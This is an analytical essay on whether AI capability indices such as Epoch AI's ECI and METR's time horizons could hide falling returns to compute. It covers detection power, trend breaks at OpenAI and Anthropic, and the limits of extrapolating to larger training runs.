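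Halving the returns to scale would slow the trend by only 0.13 units a year, so an equal rise in the contribution from methods would leave the trend unbroken. Existing estimates are too rough to rule this out. Because the slopes of the three Llama families differ so much, Ho and colleagues can say only that methods add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year with compute held fixed. Faster growth in compute could also hide the fall in returns, but no company could pay for 20-fold growth for many years.

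The hidden fall in returns would matter a lot to a developer planning a larger model. With existing methods, ten times more compute would add about 5 ECI points instead of 9, and the developer could not predict this from the past trend.

Falling returns to compute could lead to better methods, so it need not be a coincidence if the two happen together. Developers put their effort where they expect the most improvement for the resources used. If larger pretraining runs disappoint them, they have a reason to move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did after GPT-4.5. Better methods also need not offset the falling returns exactly for the curve to show no bend, because scatter in the scores would hide a small difference.

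Faster improvement in methods would also make the compute needed to match older models fall faster. Suppose returns have halved only for the largest runs, while smaller models still gain at the old rate. If methods add 0.42 units a year, the compute needed to match a given older model falls by a factor of $e^{0.42/0.168}$, or about 12, each year, instead of 6. Even this difference would be hard to notice. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated a 9-fold yearly saving, with a range from 3 to 40, which includes both 6 and 12.

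A slow decline in returns is even harder to detect. If five successive tenfold increases in compute added 11, 10.5, 10, 9.5 and 9 index points, a straight line through the first and last points would gain 10 per step and never be more than 1.5 points from the curve. On a chart where models trained with the same compute routinely differ by several points, the line would appear to fit well. It would predict 30 points from the next three tenfold increases, but if the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the total would be only 24.

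### How soon would a slowdown show?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method detects a change of pace. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which models suddenly start improving faster while new benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. They then calculated the index and fitted two connected lines to the best models, letting the fit determine the date of the break. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level.

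The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no change of pace, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 periods out of 100, and the method detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only about 40 percent of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

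Those simulations tested accelerations, which are easier to detect than slowdowns. Doubling a pace of 14 ECI points a year changes it by 14 points a year, while halving it changes it by only 7. A slowdown also makes new records rarer, so a chart of record-setting models gains fewer data points, even though detecting the smaller change requires more.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough calculation of how long an analyst would have to wait. They include 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, or about one every two months. The scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation $s$ of about 1.2 points. For new records at times $t_i$, with an average time of $\bar{t}$, the standard error of the slope is:

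$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Four records spread evenly over six months give a slope with a standard error of 3.2 points a year. The earlier slope has a standard error of about 0.6 points a year. The table shows the estimated statistical power, the probability of detecting a real change, at the 5 percent significance level, taking both errors into account. It covers falls in pace from 14 points a year to 7 and to 10.8. Halving $k$ would cause the smaller fall if nothing made up for it and compute contributed the same share as at the starting point above.

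| Time since the slowdown | New records | Error in new slope | Power, 14 to 7 | Power, 14 to 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 5.1 | 28% | 10% |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 | 57% | 16% |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.4 | over 99% | 58% |
| 18 months | 10 | 0.8 | over 99% | 90% |

An analyst would probably notice within a year if overall progress halved, but could easily miss a halving of returns to compute for that long, even if better methods did nothing to offset it. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows when the slowdown began, that records keep arriving at the old rate and that the models' errors are independent.

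In the real data, the last five records run from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A line through them rises by 16.7 points a year, which shows no sign of a slowdown. But the 95 percent range for that slope is about 10 to 23 points a year, which includes 10.8.

Epoch AI also calculated a range in which the next record should fall 90 percent of the time. For mid-November 2026, the range is 164 to 174, which spans about eight months of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the range, although Epoch AI had since revised how it calculates the index. A record of 165 would have been well below the trend line but still consistent with it.

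### The breaks that researchers have found

The index has not risen at a steady pace. Ho and colleagues found that its growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. This was just under the doubling they had set as their threshold, so their detection method would not have flagged it. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a better test than measuring how closely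 each curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a more flexible curve nearly always matches that data more closely.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters little for the next few months but a lot for a forecast several years ahead, because the gap between a straight line and an accelerating curve widens over time.

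WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. One explanation is that the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI may have missed a real break. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress in other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

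METR reported a more recent break after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9.

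The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. EconoTimes also reports METR's warning that training too closely to benchmarks, or Anthropic's fairly slow progress in earlier years, could have made the acceleration look larger than it was.

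Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published points also fit more than one shape. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph using different groups of models. The points fitted quite well to a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Without the Mythos models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These slopes can't both last, because the other models would soon overtake the stronger Mythos models. dprkay suspects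 that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos.

The fast pace had not clearly slowed by December. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic reported an AECI score of 186.3 for an internal model, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2. At 29 points a year, that lead is about three months of progress.

### One record line, several companies

Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in late 2025, while the ECI record kept rising at a steady 14 points a year. nostalgebraist explains this by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, and its models overtook the others and set the record. Anthropic's rate showed no such change that year but about doubled in late 2025, on both the public ECI and the AECI, and its models then caught up with OpenAI's. Each company accelerated once, so the two doublings did not combine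 into a fourfold increase in the record's pace.

nostalgebraist suggests that the Anthropic break may be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. METR's guess is different. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI systems that help with research, though it considers this very uncertain and thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. These explanations lead to different forecasts, since a company can adopt a new training method only once, while AI assistance could keep increasing.

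The record can also hide a slowdown when it passes from one company to another. For example, company A starts at 140 on the index and gains 14 points in the first year but only 7 in the second. Company B starts at 130 and gains 14 and then 24. The record rises in a straight line from 140 to 154 to 168, although A's yearly gain has halved. If A slowed down because larger training runs had stopped helping much, the record would not show it.

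A combined total can also bend when the mix of companies changes. In Todd's revenue figures, OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company's own growth rate rises.

### Why dated breaks say little about returns to compute

A break in a chart of capability by date shows that $k \ln g + \Delta b$ changed, but not which part of it changed. If the yearly rise doubles, developers may have started to increase compute faster, found better methods, or found ways to gain more from each tenfold increase in compute.

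The arrival of reasoning models suggests that new methods caused the 2024 break. METR had access to internal data on training compute and concluded that faster growth in compute did not cause the Anthropic break, which leaves better methods or a higher $k$ as possible causes. Public data can't distinguish between these two, because nobody outside the companies has a family of recent frontier models trained with one recipe at several sizes. The cause of the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss is just as unclear, since it could have been a return to larger pretraining runs.

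The same reasoning applies to a downward bend. In the last scenario of the earlier table, compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and the index rises a third more slowly. A reader of the chart might conclude that scaling had stopped working, although each tenfold increase in compute would still add as much to the index as before. Such a slowdown may well happen. Ho and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who argue that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build.

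Reinforcement learning could itself produce a bend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast that followed METR's January 2026 update, predicts that the growth of time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If a developer raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1 to 50 percent over two years, while total compute grows 4.5-fold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows about 32-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, it can grow only 4.5-fold a year. Reinforcement learning's yearly contribution to capability would then fall by more than half, even if each tenfold increase in its compute still brought the same gain.

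METR's November update still found roughly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. dprkay thinks the share of compute going to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again. If so, part of the recent pace came from a shift of compute toward reinforcement learning that developers can't repeat.

A bend on a chart with compute on the horizontal axis would be more relevant, but it wouldn't be decisive either. The end of the line could flatten because compute for recent models was overestimated, the benchmark has a ceiling, or a few large models were trained badly. Even a real fall in $k$ might apply to only one method. LSTMs, for example, gain less than Transformers from the same increase in compute, so a developer who had tried only LSTMs might have concluded that scaling was nearly finished.

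### Beyond the last point

In their three-year forecast, Ho and colleagues predict a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they convert into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast requires the sum of all the contributions to stay constant, but $k$ can change, so falling returns would not make it wrong if methods improved fast enough. So far the forecast has been too low. In the fifteen months after GPT-5, the record rose by 24 ECI points, or about one unit on the original scale, while the trend implied about 0.7.

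There is less evidence to support a forecast of what a particular larger run will achieve. Such a forecast depends on $k$ staying the same at a scale where nobody has measured it, and on the developer finding enough good data, training tasks and working hardware to use the compute as well as before. For a company whose models have all used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use more than 100 times as much compute as any of them. The estimate of $k$ comes from three Llama families that only go up to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their slopes already differ by a factor of 1.7.

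Small experiments can reduce the uncertainty before a company commits to a large run. A developer can use the new recipe to train a series of increasingly large models, predict the result of the next one and check the prediction. But success at one scale doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than a single cluster could supply, a problem that smaller runs would not have revealed.

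Using an extended line to predict practical ability requires another assumption. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points at five points per doubling. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Work inside a company is messier than METR's test tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that the index has stopped rising. But a developer could pay for ten times more compute, gain the expected nine index points, and still get a model that handles much shorter tasks than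 the extrapolation predicted.
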